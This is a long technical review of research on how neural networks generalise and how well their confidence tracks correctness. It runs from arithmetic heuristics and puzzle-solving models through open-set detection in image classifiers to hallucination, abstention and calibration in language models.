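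To find which components mattered, the researchers replaced one component's activations with those it produced on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and checked whether the answer changed. They then did the same for single neurons. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each later layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Rules like these can combine to give an exact answer. If one neuron supports answers from 150 to 180, another supports answers from 130 to 160, and a third supports answers ending in 8, only 158 fits all three rules.

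Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types and then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% to 66% on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero because several other rules supported the same answer. Switching off the neurons that should matter for one particular problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of others.

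Both a single rule and a patchwork of rules can work by adding up partial evidence. In modular addition, each of the five frequencies alone barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones, but a single formula covers every pair of numbers. The rules in Llama 3 8B have gaps. For example, a neuron for even numbers may respond to most of them but miss 226. The model's wrong answers fit this explanation. Problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

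Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many stages of training. Across these copies, the rules built up gradually, and they already produced most of the correct answers at the earliest stage tested. Later copies showed no sign of a switch to a general method like the one in grokking. However, all four models treat numbers such as 226 as single symbols, which makes the digit-by-digit methods taught in schools harder to learn. A model that reads separate digits or writes out its steps might work differently.

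### A puzzle solver that cannot stop

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026), an interactive article published in September, lets readers inspect a model's successes and failures. Bhatia trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The training data consisted of a million random starting boards, each followed by the moves a program used to solve it and a full stop to mark the end.

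On 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, the model played exactly the moves the program would have played. It solved two of the other four by a different route. It could not have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It failed similarly on an already solved board, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

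Bhatia attributes the failure to the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards probably included none. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect at the difficulty levels common in training and fell sharply on easier boards.

But the solved board was not new to the model, since every training solution ended there. In 2,998 test games, the model reached that board by its own moves and correctly stopped. It failed when the same board appeared at the start, although a rule based only on the current board would work in both cases. The taxi models failed in a similar way, often treating the same intersection differently depending on the route that led there.

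### Rules and patches in the same network

These findings are compatible because a network can use different methods for different inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of Othello games, the model often represents the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough at that stage, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But changing the model's internal representation of the board changed its moves even late in the game, so the model seems to use both the board and simpler cues.

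Training a network to predict the next move also doesn't require it to distinguish boards that allow the same moves. In their study of orbits, Vafa and colleagues further trained Othello models to output the whole board. The models' boards often contained mistakes but had exactly the right set of legal moves. In another test, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the models on a small sample. The models often predicted the same label for different boards, especially boards that allowed the same moves. A model can therefore encode enough about the board to play legally but too little for a new task that depends on other details.

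The variety of the training data affects which method a network learns. When Vafa and colleagues applied their street-map test to the Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained, the model trained on random games did well. The one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, and it failed as soon as the experimenters forced unusual moves on it. A taxi model trained on random walks also handled detours much better than the models trained on shortest routes. Expert games and shortest routes contain few unusual positions, so a method that fails in such positions causes few errors in training or on an ordinary test.

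## Why a classifier's confidence tracks familiarity

Like Bhatia's puzzle solver, image classifiers often give confident answers to inputs they cannot handle, partly because the formula that turns logits into probabilities can still give a high probability when the logits have fallen a lot.

### How a weak match becomes a confident answer

The formula is known as softmax. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total for all the classes:

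pₖ = e^(sₖ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ),

where sₖ is the logit for class k and pₖ is its probability. Suppose a classifier for ducks, gulls and owls gives a photograph of a duck the logits 8, 2 and 1. The three powers are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probability of "duck" is 2,981/2,991, or 0.997.

A puffin belongs to none of the three classes but has some of a duck's features, so its logits might be 3, 1 and 0.5. The powers are now about 20.1, 2.7 and 1.6, and the probability of "duck" is still 0.82. The top logit has fallen by more than half, but a system that answers whenever its confidence is above 80% would call the puffin a duck.

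Softmax loses this information because only the differences between logits affect the result. Logits of 8, 6 and 5.5 also give a top probability of 0.82, although they indicate a much stronger match with all three classes. The probabilities must also add up to 1 across the known classes, which leaves no room for "none of these". (Language models use the same formula to choose their next word, but confidence in a whole answer is a separate problem.)

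### What a detector of new categories detects

Open-set recognition means classifying objects from known categories while flagging any from categories absent in training. A species classifier needs to do this because biologists keep discovering new species. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) distinguishes this task from OOD detection, where the test images come from a different dataset, but finds that methods that do well on one task tend to do well on the other.

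Most methods give each image a score and flag the image if the score is too low. The simplest scores are the highest softmax probability and the highest logit. Researchers usually compare methods by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study. Here it measures how often an image from a known category scores higher than one from a new category.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes a reason why the highest logit works well. Each logit is a weighted sum of the network's features. Under the hypothesis, a new object gets a low top logit mainly because familiar features are absent, rather than because the network detects anything new. The puffin would get a low score because it lacks parts of a duck, and its striped bill would have little effect on the score.

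They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and counted the features with an activation of at least 1. Images from the six known categories had about 10 such features on average, and images from the other four had about 6. This fits the hypothesis, but the missing features could have belonged to the background instead of the object.

To check, they trained a classifier on eight categories, such as dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, such as cats and buses, to serve as new categories. They then blurred the object in each picture and left the background sharp. If a feature's activation changed, the feature must have depended at least partly on the object. The object's outline remained visible, so the test could miss features that respond only to outlines.

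Dietterich and Guyer sorted the features by how blurring affected them and by the sign of their weight for the class.

| Effect of blurring the object | Feature raises the class's logit | Feature lowers the class's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation falls | Positive presence | Negative presence |
| Activation rises | Positive absence | Negative absence |

In a dog classifier, a positive presence feature might respond to fur and raise the logit for "dog". A negative absence feature lowers that logit by becoming more active when the dog disappears. If the hypothesis is right, these two types of feature should cause most of the fall in the top logit for new objects.

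In the new-category image with the lowest top logit, positive presence features lowered the logit by 6.23 compared with an average image of the predicted class. Negative absence features lowered it by 1.11, and the other two types by 0.13 and 0.05. Across all 857 images from new categories, positive presence features also accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the images that were hardest to flag, these features were more active than in an average image of the predicted class.

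Some of this follows from arithmetic, since a weighted sum can only fall if its positive terms shrink or its negative terms grow. The experiment shows that very little of the fall came from the negative terms, which would grow if new objects activated features that count against every known class.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions they drew from the hypothesis. The first was that the top logit would detect new categories better than the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for the nearest class. The Mahalanobis method uses every feature, while the logit emphasises the features that matter for a particular class. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

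| Known and new categories | Highest logit | Highest probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 known, 4 new) | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 (10 known, 10 new) | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (6 known, 4 new) | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet (1,000 known, 1,000 easy new ones) | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet (1,000 known, 1,000 hard new ones) | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

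The top logit did better than the top probability in every comparison, but by at most about three points. The large fall in the puffin's logit is therefore less useful in practice than it appears in the example, perhaps because logits also vary a lot among ordinary ducks.

The researchers also predicted that hiding part of a known object would make it look new. The AUROC for distinguishing images of known objects from images of new ones was 0.671 when the known objects were sharp. It fell to 0.540, little better than guessing, when the researchers blurred the known objects.

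Finally, they predicted that training on extra categories would help, because the network would learn more specific features. They trained one network on 10 categories from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and another on the same 10 plus 80 others. When they scored only the logits for the original 10 categories, the extra training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. This gain is large, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because under most theories a network trained on more categories would learn better features. New objects still activated fewer features than known ones after the extra training, which is more specific evidence.

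### Familiar objects in the same picture

A detector that only checks for familiar features will miss a new object that appears beside a familiar one. If a puffin is next to a duck, the duck's features are still present, so the top logit may stay near 8. Dietterich and Guyer suggest first finding the separate objects in a picture, then scoring each one. They also predicted that an attacker could easily raise a logit by slightly changing the pixels. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues confirmed this for one small network in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

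New objects that resemble known ones are also hard to detect. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They trained networks from scratch on photographs of 745 bird species and tested them on other species at increasing taxonomic distances. When they used the top logit to detect new species from the same genus as a training species, the AUROC was only 0.68. A similar test with insects gave 0.75.

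Detection generally became easier as the new species became more distant, but it got harder again for pictures of plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants were familiar because they appeared in the backgrounds of the bird and insect photographs. If so, this resembles a shortcut, because background features make a picture seem to belong to a known category.

For the same reason, a classifier that relies on the background will be as confident as usual about a duck in a wood.

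### Information that the top logit discards

The familiarity hypothesis describes how some scores work, but a network's features may contain more information about whether an input is new than those scores use. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) tested this by training a separate classifier on a network's activations to tell known categories from new ones. On CIFAR-10, with six known categories, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.776 for the network's top logit. On CIFAR-100, with 80 known categories, the figures were 0.789 and 0.717.

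The separate classifier trained on labelled examples of the new categories, which no detector has in normal use. Its success therefore doesn't show that a detector could find the information without them. Garrepalli also trained the network itself on all ten categories, including the test images, which raised the AUROC to 0.987. So on CIFAR-10, part of the shortfall came from the score and part from the features.

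Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) explain in *COSTARR* how the score loses information. The last layer gives many features a weight close to zero for a given class, because those features help to recognise other classes. An image from a new category may activate them in an unusual way, but the small weights remove most of this evidence before it reaches the logit. In the earlier example, the puffin's striped bill might activate a feature that the network uses for other birds but gives almost no weight for ducks.

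Their method therefore uses the features both before and after the last layer multiplies them by its weights. It compares this combined list, C, with the average list, μ, for training images of the predicted class:

score = λ × ½ (1 + cos(C, μ)),

where λ is the top logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists have the same pattern. For one ImageNet category, the average top logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently placed there. The average scores under the new method were 0.647 and 0.369. The selection of confident mistakes made the logits look especially unhelpful, so results on whole test sets are better evidence.

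The table gives such results for NINCO, a collection of photographs designed to contain no ImageNet categories. A network scores higher on the measure for classifying known objects correctly and for rejecting unknown ones. "Similarity to class averages" is a version of the method that uses only the unweighted features, not the logits.

| Network | Highest logit | Highest probability | Similarity to class averages | Full method |
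|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.625 | 0.664 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Hiera-H | 0.706 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.812 |

A score based on similarity to known classes beat the top logit, while the Mahalanobis distance lost badly to it in Dietterich and Guyer's tests. The Mahalanobis method estimates how all the features vary together, while the similarity score uses a cosine, which compares the pattern of activations but not their overall size. The networks and test measures also differed, so the results do not show that one kind of score is always better. In Lang and colleagues' tests, a score based on the nearest training image did worst for both the most similar and the most distant species. The top logit did best at most distances, but disagreement among several separately trained networks did best for the most distant species.

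Researchers also disagree about whether unfamiliar objects produce weaker features. Wang and colleagues found smaller activations for unfamiliar images and suggest that the top logit does well because it is sensitive to this difference. But Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that PostMax, a competing method, relies on unfamiliar images producing larger activations, and they argue that neither pattern holds for every network and class. Dietterich and Guyer's explanation therefore fits the top logit better than open-set recognition in general.

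One remedy, called outlier exposure, is to train the classifier on examples of unknown objects and reward it for giving them low confidence. It was almost perfect on the small OOD tests that Wang and colleagues used but performed poorly on larger ones. They attribute much of its success on the small tests to overlap between the unknown images in training and those in the test, which made the test images familiar to the classifier.

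### Why confidence can rise without limit

A puffin still shares many features with birds in the training data, but a classifier can also be highly confident about inputs that share almost nothing with those data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a common type of network.

A network with ReLU units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region the same units are active, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave a region and later return to it. The line can therefore cross only finitely many boundaries, and beyond some value of α it stays in one region for good. There the logits are

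s(αx) = αVx + a,

where V and a no longer change. Unless two classes happen to have exactly the same slope, the gap between the highest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to α. Softmax then gives the leading class a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5α − 1. At α = 2 the gap is 0 and the confidence is 50%. At α = 8 the gap is 3 and the confidence is 95%, and at α = 20 the confidence is 99.99%, even though the input has not become more like the leading class.

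Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only delays this growth. Not all classifiers have this problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that if a classifier's logits depend on how close an input is to particular training examples, its predicted class probabilities approach an even split as the input moves away from all those examples.

Pixel brightness is limited in real images, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, bounded inputs cannot produce arbitrarily high confidence. But the confidence can still be misleadingly high. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident and then forced the pixels back into the normal range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting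 images.

They also measured average confidence on several kinds of images after training on CIFAR-10. As a remedy, they added noise images to the training data, altered them to make the network as confident as possible, and trained it to spread its confidence evenly across the classes on those images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with altered noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
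| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

With ten classes, 10% is the lowest possible top probability, so the remedy worked almost perfectly on noise. It also helped with house numbers but not with classrooms or CIFAR-100, whose images look more like those in CIFAR-10. A classifier's low confidence on noise is therefore poor evidence that it will have low confidence on an unfamiliar object.

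### Models that estimate how probable an image is

A more direct approach is to train a density model, which estimates how probable an image is under the training data, and to flag images with a low probability. But this can fail. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) found that several types of density model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

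A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose an image consists of d numbers, each of which varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. A model that has learned this perfectly gives an image x the log-likelihood

log p(x) = constant − ½ Σ xᵢ².

For a typical training image, the sum is about d. If foreign images vary around the same average but with a standard deviation of only 0.5, their sum is about d/4, so their log-likelihood is higher by 3d/8. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the difference is 1,152. The foreign images therefore have a far higher likelihood than the training images, even though the training data contain almost no images with so little variation.

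This is possible because the likelihood of a single image differs from the chance of getting an image of that type. There are far more ways for an image to vary by the usual amount than to stay close to the average everywhere. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the house-number images, which have a similar average to CIFAR-10 images but vary less. Garrepalli tried using a density model to detect new categories and reported that it did not perform very well.

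### Drifting towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs often moved towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, this guess is the frequency of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it is 10% for each. Confidence therefore often fell as inputs became stranger, although the proof for ReLU networks suggests that it should rise.

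They tested this on eight datasets, including Amazon reviews, corrupted photographs, drawings and pictures of products. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main network's outputs generally were to the constant guess.

Smaller outputs alone would explain this result for classifiers, so Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a number and the uncertainty of that prediction. The constant guess for such a network has a large uncertainty. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predicted uncertainty grew, which smaller outputs cannot explain.

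The cause seems to lie in the later layers. Training adapts each layer's weights to the patterns that training images produce. Unfamiliar images match these patterns less well, so the activations they produce shrink from layer to layer, until the output depends mostly on constants the network adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues found that these constants alone gave outputs close to the constant guess.

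A calculation with the duck's logits shows how slowly this can reduce confidence. Suppose the constants are zero and the image's strangeness shrinks all three logits by the same factor.

| Share of the original logits that remains | Logits | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8, 2, 1 | 99.7% |
| 50% | 4, 1, 0.5 | 92.6% |
| 25% | 2, 0.5, 0.25 | 71.6% |
| 10% | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 48.9% |
| 0% | 0, 0, 0 | 33.3% |

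The logits have to shrink by about nine-tenths before the top probability falls below one half. Hein and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. Confidence fell from 95% on CIFAR-10 to between 74% and 83% on house numbers, classrooms and noise, which is closer to the constant guess's 10% but still far above it.

The two theories are compatible because they concern different ways an input can depart from the training data. Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit in one direction, which makes the activations grow too. Kang and colleagues studied inputs that become unfamiliar while staying in the normal range of values, and their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size. Noise, rotation and changes of style can weaken a network's features while keeping inputs in that range. A familiar background does not weaken them, and Kang and colleagues report an exception for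 images that an attacker has altered to raise a logit. They also say they cannot yet predict exactly when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

### Calibration as the shift grows

A classifier whose confidence falls stays calibrated only if its accuracy falls by the same amount. Suppose blurring shrinks the duck's logits to 25% of their original values, so that confidence is about 72%, and the classifier is right on half of such pictures. It is then overconfident by about 22 points, despite the large drop in confidence. If the blur removed all information and the three birds were equally common, the classifier would be calibrated again, with 33% confidence and one in three guesses correct. A partial drift towards the constant guess can therefore be worse for calibration than a complete one.

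In the best-known comparison of calibration under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on images with increasingly severe noise, blur and other corruptions. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption became more severe. Good calibration on ordinary test images did not reliably carry over to corrupted ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks generally gave the best results on corrupted images.

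One method they tested, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a number T chosen to make the classifier calibrated on held-out data. With T = 2, the duck's top probability falls from 99.7% to 92.6% and the puffin's from 82% to 60%. But the right value of T depends on how often the classifier is wrong, so a value that suits the training source will be too low once errors become more frequent. Dividing by T also keeps the logits in the same order, so the classifier's answers don't change.

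Calibration is harder to define for a puffin, since "duck", "gull" and "owl" are all wrong. What matters then is whether the system abstains. Kang and colleagues set up a task in which a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 4 and abstaining earned nothing. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

so a system should answer only when p is above 80%. A classifier that took its 82% confidence in the puffin at face value would answer and lose 4 points.

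Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, either naming a particular class or abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the constant guess for each action is its average reward, which is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. As the inputs became more unusual, the predictions moved towards these values and the system abstained more often. A standard classifier did about equally well on ordinary inputs, but it almost never abstained and earned much less reward on the most unusual ones.

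The comparison favored the reward-predicting network, because abstaining was never the correct label in the ordinary classifier's training data and the experimenters gave that classifier no confidence threshold. When they gave a classifier a threshold calibrated on the shifted test data, it earned more reward than the reward-predicting network. But engineers rarely have labelled examples of the shifted data in advance.

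Rabinowitz and colleagues tested a more realistic procedure in 2025. They chose each threshold using one collection of unknown images and then applied it to other collections, counting a response as correct if the network classified a known object correctly or rejected an unknown one. With the highest probability as the score, ResNet-50 was correct on 74.5% of images when the unknown objects were plants and on 67.5% when they came from NINCO. Hiera-H, a much newer network, reached 82.2% and 74.4%, so its accuracy still depended about as much on which unknown objects were used.

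## Whether language models can tell when they do not know

Confidence is harder to measure in a language model than in a classifier, which gives one probability to each of its classes, because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can phrase the same answer in many ways. Researchers measure its confidence by the probability it assigns to its answer, the confidence it states in words, or how often it gives the same answer when the question is repeated. They want to know whether any of these measures would warn of a hallucination, a plausible but false statement.

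### Three measures of confidence

The probability a model gives to an answer is hard to measure because it is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by giving models lettered options and recording the probability of each letter. For open questions, they showed a model its own answer and recorded the probability it gave to that answer being true. The larger models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on lettered questions, but replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both their accuracy and their calibration.

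A model can also write that it is 80% sure, or give a range of numbers. Researchers score a stated probability like any other, and score ranges by their coverage, which is how often the model's ranges contain the true value. Ranges stated with 90% confidence should have 90% coverage.

To measure agreement, researchers ask a model the same question several times and count how many answers match in meaning. Invented answers often differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. But agreement cannot expose an error that a model makes consistently, such as a popular misconception (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026).

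All three measures can serve as a score for each answer, and such scores can be judged in several ways. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC here measures how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better.

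| Confidence given | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 99% for right answers, 90% for wrong ones | 0.28 | 1 | 0.24 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The second model's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but a user who took its 90% confidence literally would trust every wrong answer.

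### A signal for familiar names

Some language models contain features that distinguish names they can recall facts about from names they can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set.

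The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The second feature seems to respond to the name as a whole, since the altered film title consists of common words.

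To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activations x:

x_new = x + αd.

Turning up the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common, and in one case the model invented facts about a made-up player named Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in larger models.

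These additions were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of their normal role. Removing a feature tests that role better. When the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

The unknown-name feature also made later parts of the model attend less to the name, from which they normally retrieve facts. It can therefore block recall as well as encourage refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the version of Gemma 2 that had not yet learned to refuse, so the later training probably reused an existing signal.

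### From a familiar name to an invented fact

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximation of the model that was easier to interpret, used it to work out which features influenced which, and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

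A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks Claude a question. When the question is about a name Claude knows, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features. Claude answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know.

This mechanism fails when Claude recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name weakly activated several of the known-answer features, which suppressed the default refusal. Claude then named a famous deep-learning paper, which was plausible because it associated Karpathy with deep learning, but he did not write it.

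The researchers could switch the refusal on and off by changing the known-answer features.

| Question | Usual response | Known-answer features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Turned up | Names a seemingly random sport |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher | Declines | Turned up | Invents an answer |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Turned down | Sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
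| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names the wrong paper | Turned down | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy result is the most informative, because the intervention stopped a hallucination that occurred naturally. But the changes had to be large compared with the features' usual activity, and turning up the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their examples from cases where the method worked.

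Partial knowledge can be riskier than none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can decline to answer, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

### Answering despite a warning signal

A model may also answer when its activations indicate that it shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions included some with no definite answer and some whose answer was missing from the accompanying text. Before a model wrote anything, they calculated

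Δ = (highest logit of a token that begins an answer) − (highest logit of a token that begins an abstention).

Δ is positive when the leading answer token is more probable than the leading abstention token. For one unanswerable question, Δ was 3.25 in a Qwen model, so the answer token was about 26 times as probable.

Across all the models and tests, Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was zero or positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small share of each model's components. Those in earlier layers tended to favour answering, and those in later layers favoured abstaining too weakly to offset them. Amplifying the components that favour answering nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying those that favour abstaining, even by a factor of 1,000, hardly reduced unsupported answers.

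Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. A small classifier they trained on the same components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than Δ at deciding when to answer, so the components held information that the models didn't fully use. But like any probe, the classifier learned from labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that the models had already computed which questions to decline. Detecting that a question has no answer is also different from detecting that the model hasn't learned the answer.

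### Why a calibrated model still invents birthdays

Training a language model to predict text with cross-entropy loss encourages it to be calibrated, because a systematically overconfident model could lower its loss by spreading its probability more widely. But calibration does not prevent hallucination. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it can be calibrated by giving each date a probability of about 1/365, but any date it then writes is almost certainly wrong.

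Kalai and colleagues used this idea to estimate how often such models must invent facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others the training text leaves out, much as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing species for the first time can expect to find more. The theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, and it applies to calibrated models before further training. A model can avoid these errors by learning when to say "I don't know".

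### Learning to guess or abstain

Developers then train the model on example questions and answers, a step called fine-tuning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions depend on the answers paired with unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. A model that cannot connect such a question to its answer can still lower its loss by learning which answers usually go with questions of that kind. This resembles the drift towards a constant guess in image classifiers.

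They tested this with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. In one experiment, the correct answers to familiar multiple-choice examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar examples were always B or C. On new questions, the model chose the right letter more often when the question was familiar, and its answers approached an even split between B and C as questions became less familiar.

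In another, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model gave this response more often the less familiar a new question was. A control model trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but assigned regardless of familiarity, used the phrase about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the model also has to learn when to abstain.

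Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Both of their reward schemes gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options is then worth

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75.

When abstaining also carried a 3-point penalty, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. It increasingly abstained on them when there was no penalty for doing so. Kang and colleagues changed the model's behaviour without giving it any new knowledge.

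Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models reward guessing in the same way. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns nothing, the expected score of an answer with a probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p)L.

Answering is worthwhile only when p is above L/(1 + L).

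| Cost of an error (L) | Expected score of a guess with a 30% chance | Answer only above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If a correct answer scored 1 point, an error −1 and an abstention 0, o4-mini would average −0.51 per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04.

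The scoring argument shows that a developer who selects models by accuracy will favour those that guess. It doesn't show how much hallucination results from this. Kang and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence that rewards can produce guessing, but it used one small model and rewards designed for the purpose.

### Confidence in finished models

Post-training, all the training that follows text prediction, can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 charts, which show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar change in 2022 in models trained on human feedback, but temperature scaling corrected most of it on several tests, so the probabilities there still contained useful information about which answers were right.

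Newer models are still overconfident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each question came with a scoring rule equivalent to deducting 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often when the penalty was higher. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 points means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

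The researchers also tried a simple agreement check. A model answered each question twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. Without a stated scoring rule, this reduced errors but also reduced the number of right answers, so an accuracy ranking would have penalised it. With the rule stated, the check improved scores for every model at every error cost. (When errors cost nothing, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

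This experiment measures overconfidence from what the models answered, not from their internal probabilities. It tested only finished models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the overconfidence.

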